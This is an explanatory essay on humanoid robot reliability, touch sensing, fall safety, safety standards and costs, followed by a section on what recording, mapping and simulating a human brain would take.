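If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99.5%. This raises its success rate on the 20-step job from 36% to about 90%. Learning to recover from mistakes can therefore help as much as learning to avoid them. Helix 2.5 can already recover to some extent. It stepped back and changed its stance when it was badly placed for a movement. But a robot can't repair some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

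High reliability also takes many trials to demonstrate. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 jobs without a failure. A company therefore needs roughly 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Figure's 140 attempts per chore would not have been enough even if every one had succeeded.

### Will more data be enough?

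Optimists think these failures will shrink as companies collect more data. Figure pretrained versions of its model on one, two, four and eight units of Index data and kept everything else fixed. Each doubling of the data reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movements. The first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the total change. Language models have improved along similarly smooth curves, so their developers could estimate the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power because it expects robots to improve in the same way.

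But the curve measures prediction error, not completed chores. A fall in error could come with a large rise in completed chores. If a robot halved its failures per toy from about 6% to 3%, its success at tidying the whole room would rise from 40% to about 65%. Alternatively, the remaining failures could come from situations that more recordings of the same kind would not cover. The error could then keep falling while the success rate stalled. Success rates for all four versions in the same homes would be much better evidence than the curve alone.

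Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed to the robot's 183 failures. Zhao's company is building a rival home robot, but his objection seems reasonable, since few people would leave a robot unsupervised around small children or breakable objects if it failed at almost half its chores. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the robot motion-control company Synapticon, went further, saying the results prove that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise. By generalising, he means working in a new place every time.

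That definition seems too strict. Both of Figure's versions learned from the same examples of each chore, but the one with broader pretraining did nearly seven times as well in homes that were new to both, so something must have carried over. A better objection is that developers had trained for each of these successes. Figure used three policies for three chores, Physical Intelligence collected data for each of Holson's tasks, and entrants to Table30 know what their robots will have to do. The reporter for 极客公园 suggests that such models mostly link images to movements. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model may keep repeating a movement that isn't working because it can't identify the cause.

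How much this matters depends on how much data each chore requires. At nine hours of recordings per chore, a thousand chores would take 9,000 hours, or about five years of work for one person. A well-funded company could easily afford that. But Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times more data. If new objects and new rooms each count as one step, the thousand chores would take 900,000 hours, or about 500 working years. Optimists answer that pretraining provides most of this data once, for all chores together. Sceptics expect companies to keep having to collect a large part of it for every new chore.

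The evidence currently favours the optimists on new rooms and objects, and the sceptics on new tasks. An experiment could settle much of the remaining disagreement. A developer would freeze its model, and outsiders would pick fifty ordinary chores at random and have the robot try them in unfamiliar homes. The developer would have to show that its pretraining data contained none of those chores, since even a small share of a collection like Index can include hundreds of hours of examples. The developer would then repeat the test with models trained on increasing amounts of data. If success on the untaught chores rose steadily with the amount of data, the optimists would be largely right. If it stayed near zero while the taught chores kept improving, companies would only be adding more narrow skills.

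Few developers are likely to agree to such a test soon, and RoboColosseum's Open Track is the closest existing substitute. An easier measure to track is how many hours of recordings a model needs before a robot can succeed at a new chore in 90% of attempts in homes it has never entered. If that number falls from hundreds of hours to a few minutes over successive models, having to teach the robot each chore will matter much less.

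## What keeps humanoid robots from matching human hands and working safely beside people?

In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks argues that more recordings won't help robots much with skilled hand work, because a camera records how a hand moves but not what it feels. He also argues that a full-size walking robot is dangerous to stand near because it can fall. Builders have partial solutions to both problems, and these have improved since he wrote the essay.

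### How much do hands depend on touch?

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force. Brooks illustrates why this sensing matters with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

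The experiment is vivid, but it doesn't show that touch is indispensable. A robotics researcher replied under the essay that the woman had relied on touch all her life and still found another way within about 20 seconds. The researcher's own group has built soft robot hands that handle objects for long periods with no sensors at all, because flexible fingers mould themselves to whatever they hold. (The same researcher agrees with Brooks that dexterity will need sensing in the end.)

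Many useful tasks also need very little touch. Holson, whose chores robots completed so quickly, points out that a robot can fold a towel with a simple pinch, check its grip by camera and be off by a centimetre or more without spoiling the result. This is probably one reason laundry appears in so many demonstrations. Brooks's counterexample is reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, telling the objects apart by feel and pulling out the right one. He says factory workers do this kind of task all day. The first step of Brooks's argument therefore holds for some manual work, but a robot without touch could still do much of the rest.

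### What can robots learn from video alone?

Brooks also says that companies are training humanoids mainly on video. He cites Figure, which collects recordings of humans, and Tesla, which decided to replace motion-capture suits with cameras on workers' helmets and backpacks. Teleoperation does not supply the touch information that video lacks, since the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot's hand touches.

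The best reply came from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on up to 20,854 hours of video from cameras on people's heads. Software estimated the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame, and the recordings contained no force or touch readings. They then fine-tuned the model on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and ran it on a robot whose hands had 22 movable joints each. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The robot's average score rose from 0.30 out of 1 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, and it was still rising as more video was added.

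The model's error in predicting hand movements fell just as steadily:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

Here $D$ is the amount of human video. The paper gives it in hours, but the formula only makes sense in thousands of hours, since otherwise the error would be negative. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. This can't continue forever, because the error would reach zero at around three million hours.

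These tasks are far more delicate than folding towels, so the result counts against the strong claim that video can't teach dexterity. But it doesn't show mastery. The score gives partial credit (0.5 for lifting a single card without sorting it), and each version of the model had only ten to sixteen attempts per task. In a harder test with one robot demonstration per task, the robot unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time. Some failures came from losing a stable grip after the cap was off, which a sense of touch might well have helped prevent.

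Other groups report similar trends. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a robot's success rate on manipulation tasks outside its training examples rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 44.1% with 30,000, although the comparison did not hold computing power fixed. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and number of training steps the same, and success rose with every addition of human video up to 7,831 hours. In *UniWAM* (2026), however, adding human video to a small amount of robot data made the robot worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved along a predictable curve with more data, larger models and more computing power. It also warns that controlled studies are rare, and that success rates from a few dozen trials leave the exact shape of any curve uncertain.

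Precision may be where such curves let builders down. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robot arms to put a peg in a hole, and varied the clearance $P$ between them. The number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate followed

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

where $m$ and $n$ are constants and $c$ is a limit that depends on the whole system. In the main setup $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. By this formula, tightening the clearance from 5 millimetres to 4 multiplies the data by almost as much as tightening it from 10 to 5, and no amount of data gets past 2.35. But the limit moved when the researchers changed the equipment. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, it rose to 3.85 millimetres. Demonstrations that went straight into the hole, without hesitant corrections, lowered it to 1.27.

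The study did not test touch sensors, and physical robots may behave differently. Still, it supports a milder version of Brooks's view: that more data improves a robot up to a limit, and better sensors raise that limit.

### Can engineers record touch as they record sound?

Brooks's most original step concerns the success of end-to-end learning, in which a network learns to go straight from input to output without hand-written rules in between. Optimists expect it to do for hands what it did for speech, images and text. He replies that in all three cases engineers had first put the input into a helpful form:

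- Speech systems cut the sound into slices of around 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands.
- Image systems arrange the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, and the network's design lets it recognise a cat in any part of the picture.
- Language models break text into about 50,000 common word fragments and turn each fragment into a long list of numbers.

Much of this preparation came from telephones, photography and writing, which were developed to carry speech, pictures and words to people elsewhere. People have never had a comparable technology for recording touch and replaying it to someone else. Brooks concludes that nobody yet knows what touch data a learning system should receive.

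Language models give some reason to doubt this argument. Many experts thought a machine could not become fluent in language without some experience of the things words refer to. Language models became fluent without it, which Brooks admits surprised him too, so an input that seems essential may not be. The comparison is imperfect, though, because language models had an enormous supply of text to learn from, and a robot that misjudges a grip can break something.

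Since he wrote, researchers have begun to build the missing technology. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) describes gloves that measure pressure at 360 points on each hand, 60 times a second. Its model uses 320 of those points, and the robot's hand has sensors at the same 320 points, so a recording of a person's touch has the same form as the robot's sensor readings. *GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) doesn't require matching sensors. A glove records fingertip force in newtons, and software estimates the same quantity for a robot hand that has no touch sensors.

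These recordings can improve a robot's work. In *OSMO* (2025), researchers at Meta and two American universities built a glove with 12 sensors for pressure and sideways force, then used only human demonstrations to train a robot to wipe a surface. The robot succeeded 72% of the time, more often than vision-only versions, because it no longer failed by losing or misjudging contact. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added touch to an existing vision-language-action model with 50 demonstrations per task and averaged 71.3% success on four real tasks. It used a ready-made network to convert raw touch signals into a compact form, roughly the kind of input stage that Brooks found missing.

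His claim that nobody can store or transmit touch is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, but the recordings are still crude. Each fingertip in *DexTouch-WM* has 16 sensing points, against about 1,000 receptors in a human fingertip, and they measure only pressure, while skin also senses stretch, vibration and temperature. As late as October 2026, *Tactus* (2026) described its glove as the first to combine calibrated fingertip force with hand tracking that works when an object hides the fingers. A robot may not need 1,000 sensors per fingertip, but the experiments so far cover only a handful of tasks, and their success rates are too low for unsupervised work.

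Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most policies map what the robot senses now to what it does next, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. *DexTacWAM* (2026) goes some way towards this by training a model to predict how contact will change as the hand moves. It is an open question whether this kind of prediction amounts to planning.

### The 100,000-year data gap

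Even if robots were recording the right kind of data, they might have far too little of it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (August 2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-and-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of teleoperated work.

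The method is to convert words and pictures into human time. For text alone, if a model trains on $W$ words and a person reads $r$ words a minute without ever stopping, the reading time in years is

$$T = \frac{W}{r \times 525{,}600}$$

since a year has 525,600 minutes. At 250 words a minute, 13 trillion words take about 99,000 years. Dividing that by one year of robot data gives a gap of roughly 100,000 to one. Goldberg adds that at the current rate of collection, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

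That last remark is a good joke and a poor forecast, because the rate has not stayed still. *Physical AI* reports that the company Generalist AI has trained on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. This is about 31 years, which shrinks the gap to around 3,200 to one. Figure's claimed 50,000 hours of human experience a day would add up to 100,000 years in under half a century at a constant rate, and companies are still expanding. (Figure is counting human behaviour, which is less directly useful than robot data.)

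A deeper objection is that reading time is an odd unit for comparing robot data with text. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words, while an hour of robot work produces video from several cameras and a continuous record of every joint. Most of that recording is repetitive, so the hour of robot work could be more or less useful for training than the hour of reading. No one has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, either. Many robot models start from a network already trained on web data, so robot data doesn't have to close the whole gap.

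The variety of training data matters too, and this counts partly against the optimists. *Physical AI* describes a study in which robots improved as they trained with more objects and in more places, but extra demonstrations in familiar places soon stopped helping. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years of data by sorting over 100 million parcels. That data is excellent for teaching a robot to sort parcels, but it would teach the robot very little about making a bed.

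Goldberg is sceptical of two shortcuts, simulation and online video. Simulation works well for walking and even backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. This helps explain why robots' legs have improved faster than their hands. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he thinks software won't be able to extract precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. *EgoScale* weakens his objection to video, since its robots improved with imprecise estimates of finger positions, though these came from head-mounted cameras rather than ordinary YouTube clips.

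He still expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and advises companies to combine it with conventional engineering so that robots can earn money at narrow jobs while they collect data. Ambi follows this strategy, so he has a stake in the advice. The gap is best read as a reason to doubt that robots will repeat the sudden success of chatbots, but we can't use it to predict when general-purpose robots will arrive.

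### What happens when a walking robot falls?

People walk on springy legs that store and return energy with each step. Most current humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors that correct a stumble by quickly putting energy into the limbs. If the correction works, the legs remove that energy within a few hundred milliseconds by pushing against the ground, but if it fails, the robot falls with its heavy metal limbs moving fast. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it walks.

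Larger humanoids are much more dangerous than the small ones that look harmless in videos. Multiplying every length by $s$ multiplies a robot's volume and mass by $s^3$. Brooks uses this to estimate how much more energy the motors have to supply. The energy released in a fall grows even faster. It is about $mgh$, where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $h$ is the height it falls from. Since the height also grows by $s$, the energy grows by $s^4$.

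| Height compared with the original robot | Mass (Brooks's estimate of the energy) | Energy released by toppling |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| The same | 1 | 1 |
| One and a half times | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Double | 8 | 16 |

Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres up, a fall releases up to 1,100 joules. An exact half-height copy would weigh 16 kilograms and release about 70 joules. A real smaller robot would not be an exact copy, and lighter materials or padding would also make falls less dangerous. But Digit 5 weighs about twice as much as the earlier model, which weighed about 65 kilograms.

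An ordinary factory arm is safe once someone cuts the power, but a two-legged robot collapses. Brooks told a reader of his essay that even if a falling robot switched off its motors, its limbs would keep the energy they already had and it would still land on whoever was beside it. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned from experience that losing power is a hazard. An early Digit fell over if it lost contact with its external safety controller, so later versions come to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Even so, the company kept every Digit it had deployed behind physical barriers wherever its movement or balance posed a risk.

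Agility is trying to remove the barriers with Digit 5. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby, stops or sits down to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says of the safety problem that "we have solved it". That claim is premature because the robot ships in 2027 (Koetsier, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, 2026).

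The answer also depends on what "safe" means. Agility defines its goal, "cooperative safety", as sharing a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. A robot could meet that standard even if everyone kept away from it, as Brooks advises. This would be a real advance in a warehouse, although a robot that stops whenever someone approaches will lose working time in a busy aisle. A carer's robot has to stay safe while an unsteady person leans on it, which is much harder. Brooks doubts that walking robots will be safe at close quarters by 2036 without new kinds of mechanism.

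### Which safety rules apply?

IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, notes that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without power. The main attempt to fill this gap is ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. ISO, the international standards body, was still consulting on a committee draft in mid-2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication before mid-2028 would be ahead of schedule.

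The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it doesn't cover homes. It also excludes robots that a person steers the whole time. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots, and its new edition was awaiting final approval in September 2026. That month, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that, according to one guide, none of five ISO documents relevant to humanoids had been published. An international standard for legged robots was published around the same time, but *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (李, 2026) describes tests of performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles rather than safety requirements.

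Missing standards leave buyers without an agreed test to ask for and manufacturers without an easy way to show that they have met the law, though they don't make humanoids illegal. This will matter in Europe from 20 January 2027, when new machinery rules take effect. In the meantime, users carry the risk of injuries and damage from falls, as AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) points out. The lack of standards is likely to delay work beside people by years, but it has much less effect on robots behind barriers.

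### Hands, batteries and price

Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Factories mostly use suction cups or grippers with two parallel jaws, and one German company sells over 1,000 kinds of gripper. At the 84-second cycle of Figure's first job at BMW, a hand working 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, closes at least 200,000 times a year. More joints also mean more parts that can break. If each joint had a 2% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, a hand with 22 joints would have a 36% chance of at least one failure. A demonstration can't show how many grips a hand survives, so a buyer should ask.

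Battery life looks like an easier problem. According to Agility, Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine. Running around the clock, it could work almost 22 hours a day, compared with 16 for the previous model, which needed an hour of charging for every two hours of work. Agility's own target is more than 20 hours (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). The robot would have to recharge about 14 times a day, or about 5,000 times a year, so the price of replacement batteries could matter more than the length of each run.

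Small humanoids cost less than a car, but they are not built to lift boxes all day. There is little public evidence on what industrial models cost. Heymanoid's *Digit*, a page on an anonymous product site, gives a starting price of about $250,000 for Agility's robot. If that is right and the robot lasts five years, it costs $50,000 a year before repairs. A robot that saved 4.4 hours of labour a day, as in the earlier warehouse example, would then cost about $38 for each hour saved. That is too much for most warehouses, but mass production could lower the price, and a faster robot would do more work for the same price. Agility took in about $1.8 million in 2025 and made an operating loss of $140 million. It also reports about $300 million in orders spread over several years, so customers evidently expect the economics to improve.

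### Does the work need legs and five fingers?

The commercial case for the human form is that one machine could do any existing job. Figure also argues that a robot shaped like a person can learn more directly from videos of people.

A robot can evidently benefit from videos of people without having five fingers or walking like them. *EgoScale* got its results on a robot with humanlike hands and a wheeled base that stayed still throughout. When Zheng and colleagues applied the method to a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, human video (together with some recordings from the G1) still raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks they tried.

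Legs help on stairs, rough ground and ladders, and a two-legged robot can reach high shelves without a wide base. But most factories, warehouses and shops have flat floors. A wheeled robot with a broad, heavy base stays upright when its power fails, fits existing safety standards better and doesn't spend energy on balancing. Brooks expects the word "humanoid" to eventually include machines with wheels, grippers and any number of arms. He sells wheeled robots, but the evidence on safety also favours wheels.

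The choice of hand will probably depend on the job. Digit 5 can swap between a paddle, a pincer, a claw and a five-fingered hand, which suggests that Agility doesn't expect one hand to suit every customer. Grippers are cheaper and tougher for handling boxes and trays, but scissors, syringes and many household tools are awkward to use without several fingers. Wheeled machines with grippers will probably do most of the early work, and more elaborate hands will probably follow in jobs that justify their cost. The case for legs is strongest in homes with stairs, but homes also pose the hardest safety problem.

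## What would it take to run a human brain on a computer?

Nobody has built an emulation of a human brain, so we can best judge how close one is by looking at the work required. Researchers would have to record neurons firing in living brains, map the wiring of a dead brain, and use both sets of data to build a model that predicts what each neuron does next.

Each neuron in such a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, or parameters, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing. The map shows which neurons to connect. Researchers use recordings to help set the parameters, and they keep other recordings aside to test whether the finished model can predict activity it was not fitted to. Schons estimates that even a simple neuron needs 100 to 10,000 parameters. At 10,000 per neuron, a human brain would need nearly $10^{15}$ parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest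 AI models had in late 2025. Storing that many numbers is feasible, but finding the right values is much harder.

### Recording living brains

Researchers can give an animal's neurons a gene for a protein that glows when they fire, then film them through a microscope. In mice, this can record up to a million neurons at once, about 20 times a second according to Schons, or 20 million measurements a second. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. The number of neurons researchers can record at once has historically doubled about every five years, though optical methods have recently sped this up. At the historical pace, reaching the rate needed for a human brain would take about a century.

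Physics may make it impossible to record an entire human brain cell by cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that it will probably never be done. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Electrodes go deeper but damage the tissue they pass through. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, fine silicon probes in eight surgical patients picked up at most about 100 neurons at a time, in recordings of 10 to 20 minutes. A type of MRI that tracks brain activity covers the whole brain without surgery, but it measures slow changes in blood oxygen, averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

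Many different parameter settings can also reproduce the same passive recording. For example, two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both. To find out which, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch what changes. They can do this with light in genetically modified animals, but not in people, so most of the parameters of a human emulation would have to come from the map.

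### Four ways to improve the map

Researchers can cut up a preserved brain and spend years on it, because it doesn't have to stay alive. The fastest electron microscopes now scan the slices with 91 beams at once. The microscopes have to resolve details of 10 to 20 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices of 20 nanometres each, and a mistake in any of them can attach the rest of the fibre to the wrong cell.

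Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can do the job. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, add water and let it swell evenly. If $D$ is the smallest detail the microscope can normally resolve and $E$ is how many times longer the tissue has become in each direction, the smallest detail it can resolve in the original tissue is

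$$d = \frac{D}{E}$$

A light microscope's usual limit is about 250 nanometres, so swelling tissue 16-fold in each direction should bring it to about 16. LICONN, a method that uses this much expansion, has achieved about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth. The expansion multiplies the tissue's volume by 4,096, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become about five cubic metres of gel. Researchers can also stain chosen proteins in different colours to show what kind of synapse they are looking at, which an electron microscope's grey images mostly don't show.

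Protein barcodes make it easier to follow a neuron from one image to the next. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins. If the tracing software loses a fibre, it can look for the same combination further along. In a small block of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Eighteen markers, each present or absent, give $2^{18}$ or about 262,000 combinations. That is plenty for a small block, but in a human brain about 330,000 neurons would share each one, so researchers would need more markers and would also have to use each neuron's position. Getting the viruses into enough neurons is a bigger obstacle. Neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, and one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells.

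PATHFINDER, from Google Research, is a software-only method for tracing neurons. One stage joins traced fragments into many candidate neurons. A second, trained on neurons that people had already checked, scores how closely each candidate resembles a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this let proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue in high-quality images, although nobody had yet shown that the gain would carry over to other kinds of data.

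An international group plans to map a whole human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres. That would show cells and long-distance fibres but not synapses, so it could not supply the wiring diagram for an emulation.

### What would a human map cost?

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons considers $1 billion a plausible budget for a whole-brain map. That works out to about $14 per neuron for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, and just over one cent for a human, who has 86 billion (Schons rounds these targets to $10 and $0.01). At $100 per neuron, a mouse map would cost $7 billion and a human map $8.6 trillion. Mouse neurons currently cost more than $100 each to map because they are larger and have more branches to check.

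A price per neuron combines scanning and tracing, which have very different prospects. For scanning, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years, which is 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume:

$$80 \times 2{,}400 = 192{,}000 \text{ microscope-years}$$

Finishing the imaging in ten years would take about 19,000 microscopes. A 2023 estimate, which Zanichelli and colleagues also quote, is 30,000. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since downtime could halve the microscopes' average speed.

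Light microscopes are slower for now, but they have more room to improve. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre on a standard microscope. A design called ExA-SPIM records 56 times as many points per second, but it can't yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron. The table shows what scanning a human brain would take with each method, including a hypothetical microscope that combines LICONN's detail with ExA-SPIM's speed.

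| Method | Microscope-years | Time with 10,000 microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy with 91 beams | 192,000 | 19 years |
| Expansion with a standard light microscope | about 890,000 | 89 years |
| Expansion with the combined design | about 16,000 | 1.6 years |

Estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain range from a few billion dollars to about $100 billion, mainly because they assume different microscopes and include different expenses. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000. If the combined design cost the same, 16,000 microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and could scan a brain in a year. That excludes staff, chemicals, data storage and tracing. Each extra round of protein staining would add to the scanning time.

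Electron microscopes are far more expensive. An advanced one costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. If each lasts five years, 192,000 microscope-years would cost between about $40 billion and $770 billion. Schons estimates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, by multiplying the cost of a first mouse map by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons. Using the ratio of brain volumes instead would more than double the estimate.

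Tracing could cost even more than scanning. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that a mouse map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread and $200 million to $300 million to scan. PATHFINDER is much faster, with a reported speed of about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, paid at $10, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost about $74 million, and a human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. Software that makes a mouse map affordable could therefore still be far too slow for a human one. The $100 billion estimate assumes that proofreading will soon be almost fully automatic.

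Compression would make storage a smaller problem. Images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a seventh of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. At that ratio, the images would fill about 20 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

### Why memory runs out before computing speed

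With a finished map, someone would still need a computer that could run it. Estimates for a human brain in real time mostly fall between 10,000 and 40,000 GPUs, the processors that companies use for AI, and Schons gives 20,000. Memory accounts for most of this. If a brain has $S$ synapses, the program needs $b$ bytes to keep track of each one, and a GPU has $m$ bytes of memory, then the number of GPUs is at least

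$$N = \frac{S\,b}{m}$$

With 170 trillion synapses, 16 bytes per synapse and 80 gigabytes per GPU, $N$ is 34,000. Storing the numbers more compactly and leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce $N$ to 10,000, while keeping track of learning would increase it. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would cut the 34,000 to about 9,400. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and 1,000 trillion would require about six times as many GPUs as 170 trillion.

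The arithmetic needs fewer GPUs than storage does, because most synapses are idle most of the time. Many human neurons fire only around once a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives, and each update takes about 100 operations, the synapses together need $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, which a few hundred GPUs could handle. The neurons' own calculations take more, but about 5,000 GPUs would probably be enough for all the arithmetic. The other 29,000 would mainly store idle synapses.

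A program that updated every synapse every tenth of a millisecond would be much harder to run. It would have to read 27 exabytes from memory each second, and since one GPU can read only about three terabytes a second, it would need nine million GPUs. Faster processors won't help much, because the limit is how fast memory can be read. Every two years over the past two decades, processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, ten years would multiply processing speed by about 240, memory speed by about 10 and link speed by about 5.

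AI companies already run clusters of 100,000 GPUs, so a rich company could probably afford the hardware for this kind of model today. But the estimates assume fairly simple neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations a second for a human brain, depending on how much biological detail the model has to include. No existing computer comes close to the upper end.

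### What Fudan University simulated in 2024

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024) describes 86 billion simulated neurons and up to 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest speed, five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. According to Schons, the simulation was slow mainly because the GPUs kept having to wait for messages from one another.

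The model had a realistic number of neurons, but its wiring was largely guesswork. The team started with brain scans of one of its members and divided them into cubes three millimetres across, each representing about two million neurons on average. It used the scans to estimate how many neurons each cube contained and how likely each cube was to connect to every other. The individual connections in the model only had to fit those odds. The model's neurons had about 600 synapses each on average, which Schons says is five to ten times fewer than in a real brain.

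The team then adjusted the model until the brain scans it predicted resembled real scans of someone judging pictures. Across the cortex, the simulated and real signals correlated at 0.75. That fit is respectable, but the team tuned the model to achieve it, and a signal averaged over so many cells is very weak evidence that any single neuron behaves correctly. Two people with identical scans but different memories would get the same model. The simulation does show that existing computers can hold a network of this size, which was an open question when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap.

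### How much biology can a model leave out?

The simplest neuron models add up incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. They need as few as 4 to 40 operations for each millisecond of brain time. Models that track the channels through which charged particles enter and leave the cell can need more than a thousand, and dividing the cell into separate compartments multiplies that again. Two to five compartments may often be enough, but highly detailed models could need hundreds. Most models almost entirely omit supporting cells called glia, direct electrical connections between neurons, and the hundreds of signalling molecules called neuropeptides, which can act for far longer than an ordinary pulse.

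Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who builds AI tools for brain mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what would be good enough. This matters in practice because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers learned ten years later that a protein they had not stained was essential, they might have no tissue left to check. They would almost certainly want to get the whole process working on mice before trying it on a person.

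Since researchers can't record most of a human brain, they would also have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry. Some evidence suggests this can work. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on slices of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that models based on wiring maps have shown promise for inferring the function of individual neurons. But these studies relied on existing knowledge of the circuits, which nobody has for most of the brain.

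The usual plan is to learn the rules linking structure to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply them to larger brains. The rules might not hold in larger brains, but researchers can check some of them on living tissue that surgeons have removed from patients, by injecting current into single cells and measuring the response. This would test whether a model reproduces individual neurons and small circuits, but not whether it reproduces how billions of neurons work together. Small errors shared by all neurons of one type could still make the whole network fall silent or fire uncontrollably.

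### Most models can't learn

A brain's synapses keep changing while it runs. In one standard rule, a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. If the receiving neuron fires $\Delta t$ after the sending one, the change in strength is

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

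where $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the size of the change, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the pulses must be. The rule is easy to compute, but it gives wrong answers when neurons fire in rapid bursts. It also doesn't cover the slower changes in which neurons grow new connections and lose old ones over days or weeks.

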